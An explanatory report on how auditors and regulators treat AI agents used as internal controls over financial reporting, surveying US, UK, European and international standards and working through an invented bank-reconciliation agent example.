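# Auditing AI Agents as Internal Controls

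## Internal control, audit and AI agents

An internal control is a process that gives reasonable assurance that an organisation meets its objectives for operations, reporting and compliance. Examples are a rule that large payments need two signatures and a yearly stock count that staff compare with the records. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, because people make mistakes and sometimes collude, and no affordable set of checks catches everything. Auditors are most concerned with internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which covers the controls meant to prevent or detect material errors in published accounts. An error is material if it is big or important enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.

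Companies used to assign internal control work to employees or to programs that follow fixed rules. Some now assign it to AI agents. Auditors are treating these agents like any other control. They ask what the agent is for, test it, trace what it did and find out who supervises it. This approach assumes that methods built for people and fixed programs still work on a system whose outputs vary.

### A bank reconciliation done three ways

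A bank reconciliation compares the cash recorded in a company's books with the bank's own statement and explains every difference. Suppose a customer pays two invoices, one for $4,000 and one for $2,150, with a single transfer. An intermediary bank deducts a $20 fee, so $6,130 arrives. The books show two unpaid invoices, while the statement shows one deposit that matches neither invoice nor their total.

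An accountant working by hand looks up the customer, adds the invoices, recognises the missing $20 as a bank fee and records it. At the end of the month the accountant signs the reconciliation and a supervisor reviews it. A familiar weakness of this process is that tired people skip lines or sign without looking.

A fixed program applies a rule, for instance that a deposit matches an invoice when the amount and reference agree and the dates are within three days. It clears thousands of ordinary items in seconds and always gives the same answer for the same input. The $6,130 deposit fails the rule and goes to a person. A programmer could add rules for combined invoices and for fees, but somebody has to think of each case first.

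An AI agent can take an unmatched deposit, search for the customer's open invoices, read the note the customer sent with the payment, and propose that the money covers two of them less a fee, all without a rule written for that case. The same flexibility lets the agent reach a plausible but wrong answer, such as matching the deposit to two other invoices that add up to nearly the same sum. It may also handle a similar deposit differently next month.

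A reconciliation is normally a detective control, which finds errors already in the books, rather than a preventive control, which stops errors from getting in. An agent with permission to post its own matches also writes to the books, so its mistakes become new errors that another control has to find.

### What auditors test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under *AS 2201* (2007), its standard for audits of ICFR, the auditor examines the design effectiveness and operating effectiveness of each selected control. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when working as intended. A reconciliation that leaves out one of the company's bank accounts has an ineffective design, however carefully someone performs it. A control's operation is effective if the control worked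 as designed during the period under audit. Auditors test this by questioning staff, watching the work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and does not accept questioning alone.

The PCAOB's wording of both tests refers to persons with the necessary authority and competence. That wording fits the accountant and the supervisor but fits an agent poorly, because an agent has access permissions but no job title, and its competence has to be shown by its results.

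When auditors test automated controls, they rely heavily on IT general controls, which are the controls over access, program changes and computer operations that automated controls depend on. They do so because a fixed program that has been shown to apply its rule correctly will keep doing so unless someone changes it. If the company can show that nobody changed it without approval, the program itself needs little testing. The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry lower risk than one that relies on an individual, provided the relevant IT general controls are effective. Its other risk factors include the complexity of a control and the significance of the judgments made in operating it. These factors are easy to apply to a reconciliation done by hand or by a fixed program. An agent, however, is automated and also exercises something like judgment, so one factor lowers its risk while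 another raises it.

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or agent can both carry it out and approve it. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* (2006) gives the example of an employee who earns commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement for it and also reconciles the bank account. Such an employee could invent a sale and hide the missing money.

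A company has a control deficiency when a control is missing, badly designed or not working as designed, so that staff would not prevent or detect misstatements in time. The deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will get through. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of those who oversee financial reporting. Severity depends on how likely a misstatement is and how big it could be, not on whether one has happened, so a company whose books are correct can still have a material weakness. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its ICFR effective. A single slip in a control is not enough to rule that out, because the PCAOB accepts that an individual control can be effective without working perfectly every time.

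### COSO's five components

Companies and auditors need a shared idea of what a complete set of controls looks like. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that five accounting and auditing associations fund. COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013) has five components, which divide into 17 principles:

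- The control environment is the tone, structure and accountability that the board and senior managers establish.
- Risk assessment is the work of finding out what could stop the organisation meeting its objectives, and doing so again when something significant changes.
- Control activities are the checks themselves, such as reconciliations and approvals, along with the general controls over technology.
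- Information and communication covers getting reliable information to the people who need it, inside and outside the organisation.
- Monitoring activities establish whether the other components are still present and working, and bring deficiencies to someone who can fix them.

COSO meant the framework for organisations of every kind, and a small company's controls can be informal and still count as effective under it. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026), which COSO commissioned, keeps the five components and explains what each requires for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Under the control environment, for example, every tool gets a named owner with the authority to change it. Under risk assessment, a vendor's update to the underlying model counts as a significant change.

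### Why listed companies must assess their controls

American companies had a legal duty to keep accounting controls long before they had to report on them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires them, among other things, to compare recorded assets with existing ones at reasonable intervals and act on any differences. For cash, this comparison is a bank reconciliation. But an auditor who found poor controls tested the accounts more heavily. The PCAOB's layperson's guide describes how auditors were expected to "audit around" the flaws, which gave companies no reason to fix them.

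After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for ICFR and to assess whether those controls were effective at year-end. Section 404(b) requires the company's external auditor to attest to that assessment by testing it and reporting on it publicly. There is some evidence that the outside test changed behaviour. The guide cites an analyst's 2005 observation that reported deficiencies rose significantly as the first auditor reports fell due, although many chief executives had already certified their controls as effective. Compliance cost an average of roughly $4.36 million per company in the first year, much of it spent on documenting controls and repairing old faults.

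The smallest listed companies are exempt from the auditor's part, as are most companies in their first five years after going public. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed exempting many more. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) weighs the cost to smaller companies against the benefits of attestation, including that auditors may find material weaknesses management missed. The SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of about 6,000 companies would be exempt, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. These companies account for only 6.5 percent of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors.

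The exemption covers only the auditor's attestation, so management would still have to make its own assessment. If the SEC adopts the proposal, most listed companies that use an agent in their financial reporting will have to judge it themselves, without an outside opinion on their ICFR. Their auditors would still audit the accounts, but the PCAOB lets auditors test the figures directly instead of relying on controls.

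### Who audits what

Management designs and runs the controls and assesses them each year. Large companies often divide the internal work into three "lines of defence", a structure that EY's *How internal audit can govern AI risks and promote compliance* applies to AI. The business units that use an AI system form the first line and manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which writes the policies and tests the models. Internal audit, the third line, works for the company but is independent of the processes it examines. It checks both the AI systems and the governance around them.

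The external auditor is an independent firm that gives an opinion on the accounts and, where section 404(b) applies, on ICFR. How much of internal audit's work it may use instead of repeating depends on the competence and objectivity of the people who did that work, and the PCAOB does not let high competence make up for low objectivity. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the external auditor has to do itself.

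IT assurance specialists, also called IT auditors, examine systems, including who has access, how changes get approved and whether a program does what its documentation describes. They may belong to internal audit, the external auditor's team or a separate firm. Their findings feed into the wider audit because the PCAOB treats IT risks as part of the assessment of financial reporting. Their share of the work is likely to grow with AI agents. Marc Welters, chair of Norea, the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told the accountancy body ACCA's magazine (Alkan, 2026) that the question is now whether the whole process is under sufficient control, with adequate human oversight, as well as whether one output is reliable.

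### What makes a system an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing at least some of the steps itself. Most current agents contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text in response to a request, called a prompt. The tools are ordinary software functions that the model can call, such as a database search or a command that posts an entry.

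A plain chatbot and an AI agent can contain the same model, but they differ in who directs the work. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, uses this distinction to separate non-agentic from agentic systems. A person prompts each action individually in a non-agentic system, but may set only the goal in an agentic one and then review or authorise the work at certain points. An accountant who pastes a deposit and a list of invoices into a chatbot and asks for the most likely match still decides what to look up and what to post.

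Agents also differ from rule-based automation such as robotic process automation, in which software bots imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes. These bots can run through many steps and post entries without supervision, but according to Emett, they do not learn, adapt or produce outcomes beyond those explicitly programmed. A bot may follow a bad rule, but it will not make up an invoice number. Generative AI is probabilistic. It produces likely continuations of its input instead of applying a fixed rule, and its outputs can sound confident when they are wrong. The FRC sorts the faults of language models into five kinds: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

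The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Designers of a system that does the same job every time can fix the sequence of steps and leave the model only to manage their execution. The FRC treats the degree of autonomy as a design decision that trades flexibility against risk. Emett advises companies to ask first whether fixed rules or simpler machine learning would do the job more reliably than an agent. They probably would for a deposit that matches one invoice to the cent.

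### Auditors using agents, and auditors auditing them

Two changes are happening at once, and Alkan warns that people easily conflate them. The first is that audit firms are using agents in their own work. EY, whose audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year, handed part of that work to agents in April 2026. KPMG has built agents into its audit platform, and PwC has announced an end-to-end AI-integrated process for its audits of calendar year 2026. The FRC's guidance concerns this first change, since it addresses the central teams that build such tools inside audit firms.

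The other change is that the companies under audit use agents, and their auditors have to decide how to assess them. Alkan sees the readiness gap here. In a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, 78 percent lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. The figure is weak evidence about how good the controls are, because it measures confidence rather than results and Grant Thornton sells advice on AI governance.

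An audit firm and the company it audits can use identical software, but each is responsible for its own agent. The PCAOB excludes the auditor's procedures from a company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). If an audit firm's agent re-matches a client's bank lines and finds an error, the client cannot count that check as one of its controls. The audit firm has to justify relying on its agent. A company's own agent is part of what the auditor examines, and management has to answer for it.

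### The reconciliation agent

The rest of this report uses an example of the second case, a wholesale distributor whose finance department runs a reconciliation agent. The company and all its figures are invented, but the arrangement follows an example in Emett.

| Element | Set-up |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Match each line of the bank statements to entries in the company's ledger |
| Inputs | Daily bank feed, ledger, payment notes from customers |
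| Tools | Searching the ledger and the notes; posting a match; sending an item to the exception queue |
| Posting threshold | The agent posts a match by itself if its confidence is above 0.95 and no policy exception applies (such as an amount over $50,000) |
| Exception queue | All other items, each with the proposed match and supporting documents; two accountants clear it |
| Owner | The financial controller |
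| Monthly volume | 10,000 bank lines: 9,200 posted automatically, 800 queued |

Confidence here is a score between 0 and 1 that the system attaches to each proposed match. If the scores were accurate, 19 out of 20 matches scored at 0.95 would be right, but nothing guarantees that they are accurate. Even a 1% error rate in the automatic postings would put 92 wrong entries in the ledger every month without a person having looked at them.

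The controller is responsible for the agent's objectives and errors but cannot change the threshold alone. A second person must approve any change before an administrator makes it. The system logs the change, and staff then check a sample of new postings. The two accountants who clear the queue cannot access the settings. When the $6,130 deposit comes in, the agent finds both invoices and the likely fee and gives the match a score of 0.91. The match goes to the queue, where one of the accountants reads the customer's note and approves the match.

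## The bodies that set expectations and how binding their documents are

More than a dozen bodies have published documents relevant to an agent like the distributor's. Some of these documents bind the company and its auditor, but legislators and standard-setters wrote nearly all of those without agents in mind. Nearly all the documents that discuss agents in any detail are voluntary.

### What makes a document binding

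The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules bind listed companies directly, and the SEC can take a company to court for breaking them. The Act also makes PCAOB standards binding, but only on audit firms and the people who work in them. The PCAOB inspects the firms and can fine them or revoke their registration. Its standards still affect companies indirectly, because auditors ask their clients for the evidence they need to meet them.

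A professional body can discipline or expel only its own members, so its standards bind only them. Guidance is not binding, but a firm that departs from it may have to explain why to an inspector or a judge.

COSO is a private body and cannot make anyone use its framework. SEC rules, however, require management to assess internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) against a suitable, recognised framework, and the SEC has said that COSO's qualifies. Nearly all listed companies in the US use it.

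### The SEC's reminders to management

SEC staff have dealt with AI in financial reporting through speeches and statements. In June 2025 Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant, named risk assessment and the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as key safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). On 4 June 2026 Michal Dusza, another deputy chief accountant, told a conference that the pace of change made it hard to write anything prescriptive or definitive. Dusza said the staff would probably issue reminders over the next few months, according to Ho's *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*.

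Before those reminders, companies had COSO's framework and the SEC's 2007 guidance on how management should assess ICFR. The guidance carries unusual weight because, under SEC rules, a company that follows it has met its duty to evaluate its controls.

Dusza also described the staff's concerns. Management may not know which AI its outside service providers use, or what assurance it has about that AI. AI consumes a huge volume of data, and somebody has to control the quality of that data. Dusza was also concerned about the lower barrier to entry. Only a small group of people used to be able to change a company's financial systems, but companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment with AI. The distributor has tight rules for changing its agent's threshold, but those rules do not cover a spreadsheet assistant that someone in accounts payable started using last week.

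SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl issued the reminders on 3 December 2026 in *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*, a statement with a subtitle to the effect that existing principles still apply (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means what is commonly known as artificial intelligence. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the term this way (Hunter, *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, 2026).

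*美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观点新媒体, summarises Hohl's position. Hohl holds management responsible for the accuracy of the accounts and the effectiveness of internal control, and says it cannot shift that responsibility to a technology vendor. Hohl accepts that AI can make analysis more efficient and pick out unusual transactions. But AI systems are also opaque and probabilistic, and they adapt and can act autonomously, all of which can lead to error or fraud. Hohl proposes governing them through companies' existing control frameworks.

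The part on human review matters most for the reconciliation agent. Hohl wants companies to review a system more closely until its reliability is sufficiently validated. They may later cut back on checking each output in real time, but they may not give up human oversight. On this reading, the distributor can let its agent post 9,200 matches a month without a person looking at each one if it has first shown the agent to be reliable and keeps monitoring it. Hohl describes excessive dependence on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

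This is a staff statement, and only the Commission can make rules, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from the statement. The company must still meet the ICFR requirements, and Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has now told companies how the staff interpret them.

### Guidance that companies can choose to follow

COSO's February 2026 guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, is the closest thing American companies have to a manual for controlling agents. Its announcement lists automated reconciliations among the uses already under way, and prompt-based manipulation, opaque reasoning, model drift and frequent configuration changes among the risks. A 2021 COSO paper by three Deloitte staff applied COSO's separate framework for enterprise risk management to AI. The 2026 guidance builds on the 2013 internal control framework, as TSCPA's *Considering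 Recent COSO Guidance* explains, so management can use it more directly than the 2021 paper in a section 404 assessment.

The SEC's acceptance covers COSO's framework, not the papers that explain how to apply it, so a company that uses the framework can disregard the 2026 guidance without breaking any rule. It would be unwise to do so without talking to its auditor, because the auditor has probably read the guidance. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. Otherwise the company may learn only at year-end that its logs lack something the auditor needs.

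Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff, published a loosely competing framework in June 2026, titled *AI Framework: Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. Controllers and chief accounting officers from Fortune 100 and other large public companies wrote it with input from academics, and FEI sells it for $195. The framework focuses on testing a system's results rather than auditing its inner workings. It offers four approaches that companies can combine: human-in-the-loop oversight, performance testing, validation with several models, and monitoring through data analytics. It also helps companies decide which uses of AI fall within a Sarbanes-Oxley assessment.

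The FEI framework has no official standing. Its writers run the kind of controls it describes, so they know what is practical, but they also have an interest in tests their own companies can pass. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* calls COSO's framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sound, but adds that neither was designed for AI systems that make or validate financial reporting decisions.

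### What American auditors must follow

The PCAOB's standards are technology-neutral, meaning they set out what an auditor must achieve without naming the technology involved. AS 2201 has no separate test for agents. Amendments to AS 1105, on audit evidence, and AS 2301, on responding to risk, apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026. Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California Society of CPAs, reports that the PCAOB aimed these amendments at technology-assisted analysis in general. They do not specifically address AI or how audit firms govern their AI tools.

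They still affect an audit of the distributor. When auditors test a company's controls over electronic information, such as the bank feed, they must also test any relevant IT general controls. When auditors use software to pick out unusual entries, they must investigate whether those entries indicate misstatements or control deficiencies.

Inspectors can fault some bad uses of AI under technology-neutral standards. PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find anomalies in journal entries but did not document how they had calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. According to CalCPA, this is a deficiency under AS 1105 even if the AI's output was correct. Most firms believe that existing standards do not prevent them from using AI, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. It also offers no safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect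 a firm from criticism if it followed them, so firms cannot be sure how much use of AI the standards permit.

QC 1000 is the PCAOB's standard for an audit firm's own system of quality control. It covers the firm's technology as well as its people, so it bears on the agents that auditors use, not those their clients use. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2024 and proposed amendments in June 2026. One would drop a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* that the board voted in September to ease the standard. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone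 for the PCAOB'*.

The PCAOB also asked for public comment twice in 2026. In March it asked about its strategy up to 2030, including how to update auditing standards for AI in financial reporting. From June to 7 August it consulted on its agenda for standard-setting and research. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, also describes a new consultation process in its *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026), through which audit firms can ask the PCAOB's staff about applying a standard and get an informal answer.

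The PCAOB updated its agendas around the start of October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*). An agenda does not change anyone's duties, since a new PCAOB standard must first be proposed, opened to public comment, and then approved by the SEC.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes the standards for audits of private companies. Its rule on documentation, AU-C 230, applies in full to work done with AI. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the AI did and how the audit team judged its output. CalCPA points out that a note reading "AI tool was used" does not meet this requirement.

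In October 2026 the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI, which has less authority than its standards. The aid covers both clients' use of AI and auditors' own use (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). It advises auditors to find out early in the audit how far a client relies on AI, whether in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business, and to distinguish AI from standard automation when they assess risk. When auditors use AI tools themselves, the partner in charge should understand each tool and confirm that the firm has approved it.

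The AICPA still plans to add detailed material on assessing the risk of misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. This is the material an auditor of the reconciliation agent would need most. The AICPA has separately issued guidance on AI in SOC 1 and SOC 2 engagements, in which an auditor reports on the controls of an outside service provider. That guidance partly answers Dusza's question about vendors.

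### The UK, Germany and the Netherlands

European regulators have written more about AI in audits than the PCAOB has, but mostly about the tools that auditors use. The FRC's *AI in Audit* lists two main documents and classes both as guidance. The first, dated 26 June 2025, works through an example of using AI on journal entries and explains how to document AI tools. The second, dated 30 March 2026, covers generative and agentic AI and gives examples of summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test revenue.

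The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the March document as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. That document codifies good practice and is not a response to failings the FRC had found. A firm's binding duties still come from the auditing standards and ISQM (UK) 1, the quality management standard, and the human auditor remains accountable whatever tool the firm uses.

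Practitioners have found gaps in the FRC's guidance. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the English accountancy institute's technology faculty board, was disappointed that the guidance has only one paragraph, on page 35, about automation bias, people's tendency to believe what a machine produces. He also wanted advice on handling vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features that suppliers add to existing products. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and tech, noted that the guidance often assumes teams of specialists, which smaller firms do not have.

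A British auditor testing a client's agent has to rely on the general auditing standards, because the March guidance does not cover how to do this. The UK also has no equivalent of section 404(b). For financial years starting in or after January 2026, its corporate governance code calls for boards to declare whether their material controls were effective, but a company may depart from the code if it explains why.

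The IDW, the institute of German auditors, issued a standard for auditing AI systems, PS 861, in 2023, before agents were in wide use. It applies when a company commissions a separate report on an AI system, so it does not expand the ordinary audit of the accounts. IDW standards are not law, but a court or a professional tribunal may hold an unexplained departure against the auditor. According to Alkan, in June 2026 the WPK, the chamber to which German auditors must belong, updated its guidance on using AI.

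The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, published *12 building blocks for the controlled use of audit tooling* in December 2025. Alkan describes it as a shared benchmark for governance, data quality and security. The building blocks are not legal requirements, but the AFM supervises audit firms and has made AI tools in audits a priority for 2026, so a firm that ignores the building blocks is taking a risk. Norea sets professional rules for its members, who are Dutch IT auditors. These rules govern how a member examines a system like the distributor's agent, but place no duties on the company that owns the system.

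### International standards and the EU AI Act

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards that become binding when a country adopts them, as the UK has done with some changes. Like the PCAOB's, they are technology-neutral.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that works the same way but covers more than auditing. Since December 2024 the code has required accountants who intend to use a technology's output to decide whether that use is appropriate. This applies to accountants employed by companies, so it could cover the distributor's controller as well as its auditor. In July 2026 IESBA's staff issued a publication on emerging technologies such as AI (Cohn, 2026, *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech*), but staff publications do not change the code.

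Internal auditors who belong to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) must follow its Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security specialists, sets standards that bind its members and certificate holders. Both also offer material on auditing AI, but following it is voluntary.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. Following it is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it.

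The EU's AI Act is law, but most of it will not apply to bookkeeping. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not matching bank statement lines. The high-risk rules could therefore cover only some of the agents in a European finance department.

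The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Document and status | Addressed to | Force | Coverage of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Congress and SEC | Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 and SEC rules, in force | Listed companies | Law | None specific |
| SEC staff | Chief accountant's statement, 3 December 2026 | Company management | Guidance | Autonomous operation as a risk |
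| PCAOB | AS 2201, AS 1105 and AS 2301, in force | Auditors of listed companies | Enforceable standards | None specific |
| PCAOB | QC 1000, effective 15 December 2026 | Audit firms | Enforceable standard | Firms' technology in general |
| AICPA | Practice aid, October 2026, with more to come | Financial statement auditors | Guidance | Clients' AI and auditors' AI |
| COSO | Generative AI guidance, February 2026 | Organisations of every kind | Guidance | Yes, including reconciliation |
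| FEI | AI framework, June 2026 | Finance departments | Voluntary | AI in financial reporting generally |
| FRC | Guidance of June 2025 and March 2026 | Audit firms | Guidance | Firms' own agents (March 2026) |
| IDW | PS 861, 2023 | Auditors reporting on an AI system | Professional standard | AI systems generally |
| WPK | Updated guidance, June 2026 | German auditors | Guidance | Use of AI generally |
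| AFM | 12 building blocks, December 2025 | Dutch audit firms | Regulator's benchmark | Firms' audit tools |
| Norea | Professional rules | Dutch IT auditors | Binding on members | IT systems generally |
| IAASB | International auditing standards | Auditors | Binding where adopted | None specific |
| IESBA | Code of ethics, technology changes in force since December 2024 | Accountants in firms and companies | Binding where adopted | Output of any technology |
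| IIA | Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025 | Internal auditors | Binding on members | None specific |
| ISACA | IT audit standards | IT auditors | Binding on members and certificate holders | IT systems generally |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Voluntary, certifiable | AI systems generally |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and users of AI systems | Law | Only agents put to high-risk uses |

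### Whether auditors need new standards

SEC staff make the main case for keeping to existing principles. Dusza argued that AI tools vary too much and change too fast for a prescriptive text, and Hohl put that conclusion in the title of the December statement. This view has merit, because management's duty is to have controls that work, whoever or whatever performs them. If the reconciliation agent puts 92 wrong entries in the ledger each month and no other control finds them, AS 2201 already gives the auditor grounds to report a deficiency. The inspection findings on journal entries also show that inspectors can catch careless use of AI under a standard that never mentions it.

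The time it takes to bring a standard into force is another reason to prefer principles to detailed rules. QC 1000 will take effect about two and a half years after its adoption, with a round of amendments in between. If the PCAOB had written detailed rules for AI in 2024, they would probably have described chatbots that draft memos, which is roughly what audit firms were using then.

Auditors and some inside the PCAOB want it to do more. Christina Ho, then a board member, said in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology. She called for principle-based guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling their quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Dozens of comment letters followed in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*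 (2026) reports that the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a "rapid response" group to give auditors timely advice, while PwC urged the board to challenge the status quo. A working group on technology had recommended an AI risk management framework, a standard vocabulary for audit documentation and an innovation lab at the PCAOB.

Their best argument is that an audit firm may learn it has validated its AI too little only when an inspector criticises it, after the firm has signed the audit opinion. CalCPA recounts one PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might ask firms to "turn over every rock" in their model documentation. AI-assisted work could then cost more to defend than manual sampling, and firms might go back to sampling even where the AI finds more errors.

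The firms also benefit from clear guidance because they can cite it when inspectors object. RSM, a large audit firm, asked the PCAOB to evaluate auditors on their judgment in critical areas and not just on "documentation formalities". But inspectors criticised missing documentation in AI-assisted journal testing, and without a record of how a firm calibrated its algorithm, nobody can tell whether its judgment was sound.

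The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ho and the audit firms mostly want guidance and are not asking for a binding standard on AI. SEC staff have now issued some guidance, but for management, not auditors. FEI takes a middle position, that the old frameworks are sound but need a supplement.

Existing principles seem adequate on who is responsible for an agent and which kinds of control to examine, but they are much weaker on how much to test. AS 2201 does not explain how to weigh an agent's automation against its use of judgment in that decision. The auditors' requests in the comment letters mostly concern the tools they use themselves, so granting them would do little to fill this gap. For the 2026 accounts, an auditor of the distributor has to decide how much to test using general standards and the audit firm's own methods, or ask the PCAOB's staff for an informal view.

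## When an AI agent counts as a control

How an auditor tests the distributor's agent depends on what management uses it for. If a person checks every match before it reaches the ledger, the auditor can test that person's work. Otherwise, the auditor has to test the agent itself.

### Reliance on an agent's output

COSO's 2026 guidance calls it reliance when management uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. In Emett's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the postings using only the AI's output. In Emett's second example, management is not relying on the AI, because the AI only suggests the matches and the person responsible for the control re-performs all or a sample of them and documents the review. The difference is whether the person who signs off looked at anything besides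 the AI's output, which a signature alone does not show.

When management relies on AI, Emett expects the same standard of evidence as for any other ICFR control. The company documents the prompt, configuration and model version, explains how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keeps enough evidence to support the control's design and operation. For example, if a customer disputes a match from March, the distributor should be able to show which model version proposed it, what instructions the agent had and what the threshold was. Companies that do not rely on the AI can keep less evidence. Reliance also makes IT general controls significantly more important, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

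The mention of samples makes the boundary hard to apply. Suppose an accountant re-performs 60 of the 9,200 automatic matches each month. Management believes the 9,140 unchecked matches are right only because the agent did well on the 60. Emett's wording might put this under non-reliance, even though the accountant is testing the agent, not replacing it. BDO paraphrases COSO more narrowly, so that reliance exists only if management has not "sufficiently" re-performed or independently validated the work. The answer then depends on how much checking is enough. The distributor would be safer to assume that it relies on the agent for every automatic posting. The definition may also change, since Emett presents it as a working definition and KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) calls AI reliance an emerging topic.

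### Four roles for one agent

An agent can be a step in a process, a control over a process, an aid to a person who performs a control, or a monitor of other controls. The reconciliation agent could fill any of these roles with little or no change to its software.

**A step in a process.** If the agent posts customer payments and management names another check as the control, the auditor treats the agent as a source of possible errors and asks whether that check would catch them. Emett describes a company whose AI recorded expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI missed the change and left out an expense. Staff caught the omission when they analysed the month's variances, but correcting it delayed the closing of the books. The check also has to suit the error. If the distributor's agent credits a payment to the wrong customer, a review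 of overdue customer balances might reveal the mistake, but comparing total cash with the bank balance will not, because total cash is still right.

If management names the agent's matching as its reconciliation control, the auditor has to find out whether the agent itself meets the control's objective and did so throughout the period. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) explains that auditors must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of misstatements.

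KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) uses a bank reconciliation bot to show how the role changes. At first, the bot gathers the balances and calculates the difference, and an accountant re-performs its work. Later, the bot completes the reconciliation alone if the difference is within a set threshold, and KPMG calls it the "control operator". The company then needs a control over the bot's configuration, and a manager still reviews reconciliations with differences above the threshold. The example applies only partly to an AI agent because KPMG's bot follows fixed rules, so its configuration largely determines its results.

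When the distributor's agent posts automatically, it is both a process step and a control, because it makes the entry and its own match is the evidence that the entry is right. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, calls this the self-review problem and recommends evidence from an independent component. For example, a fixed program could check that the invoices, less any fee, add up to the deposit and that the paying bank account belongs to the customer. The distributor would then rely on the agent only for what the program cannot check.

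For the 800 items in the queue, the agent is a helper and the accountant performs the control. According to KPMG's 2024 guide, a company is relying on a manual control when a person reviews or re-performs AI output before it goes to the next step. The auditor asks what the accountant looked at and whether the accountant would have noticed a wrong match. The agent selects the supporting documents, so an accountant who reads only those may never see that another pair of invoices adds up to nearly the same amount. The accountant would see the other pair by opening the customer's full account.

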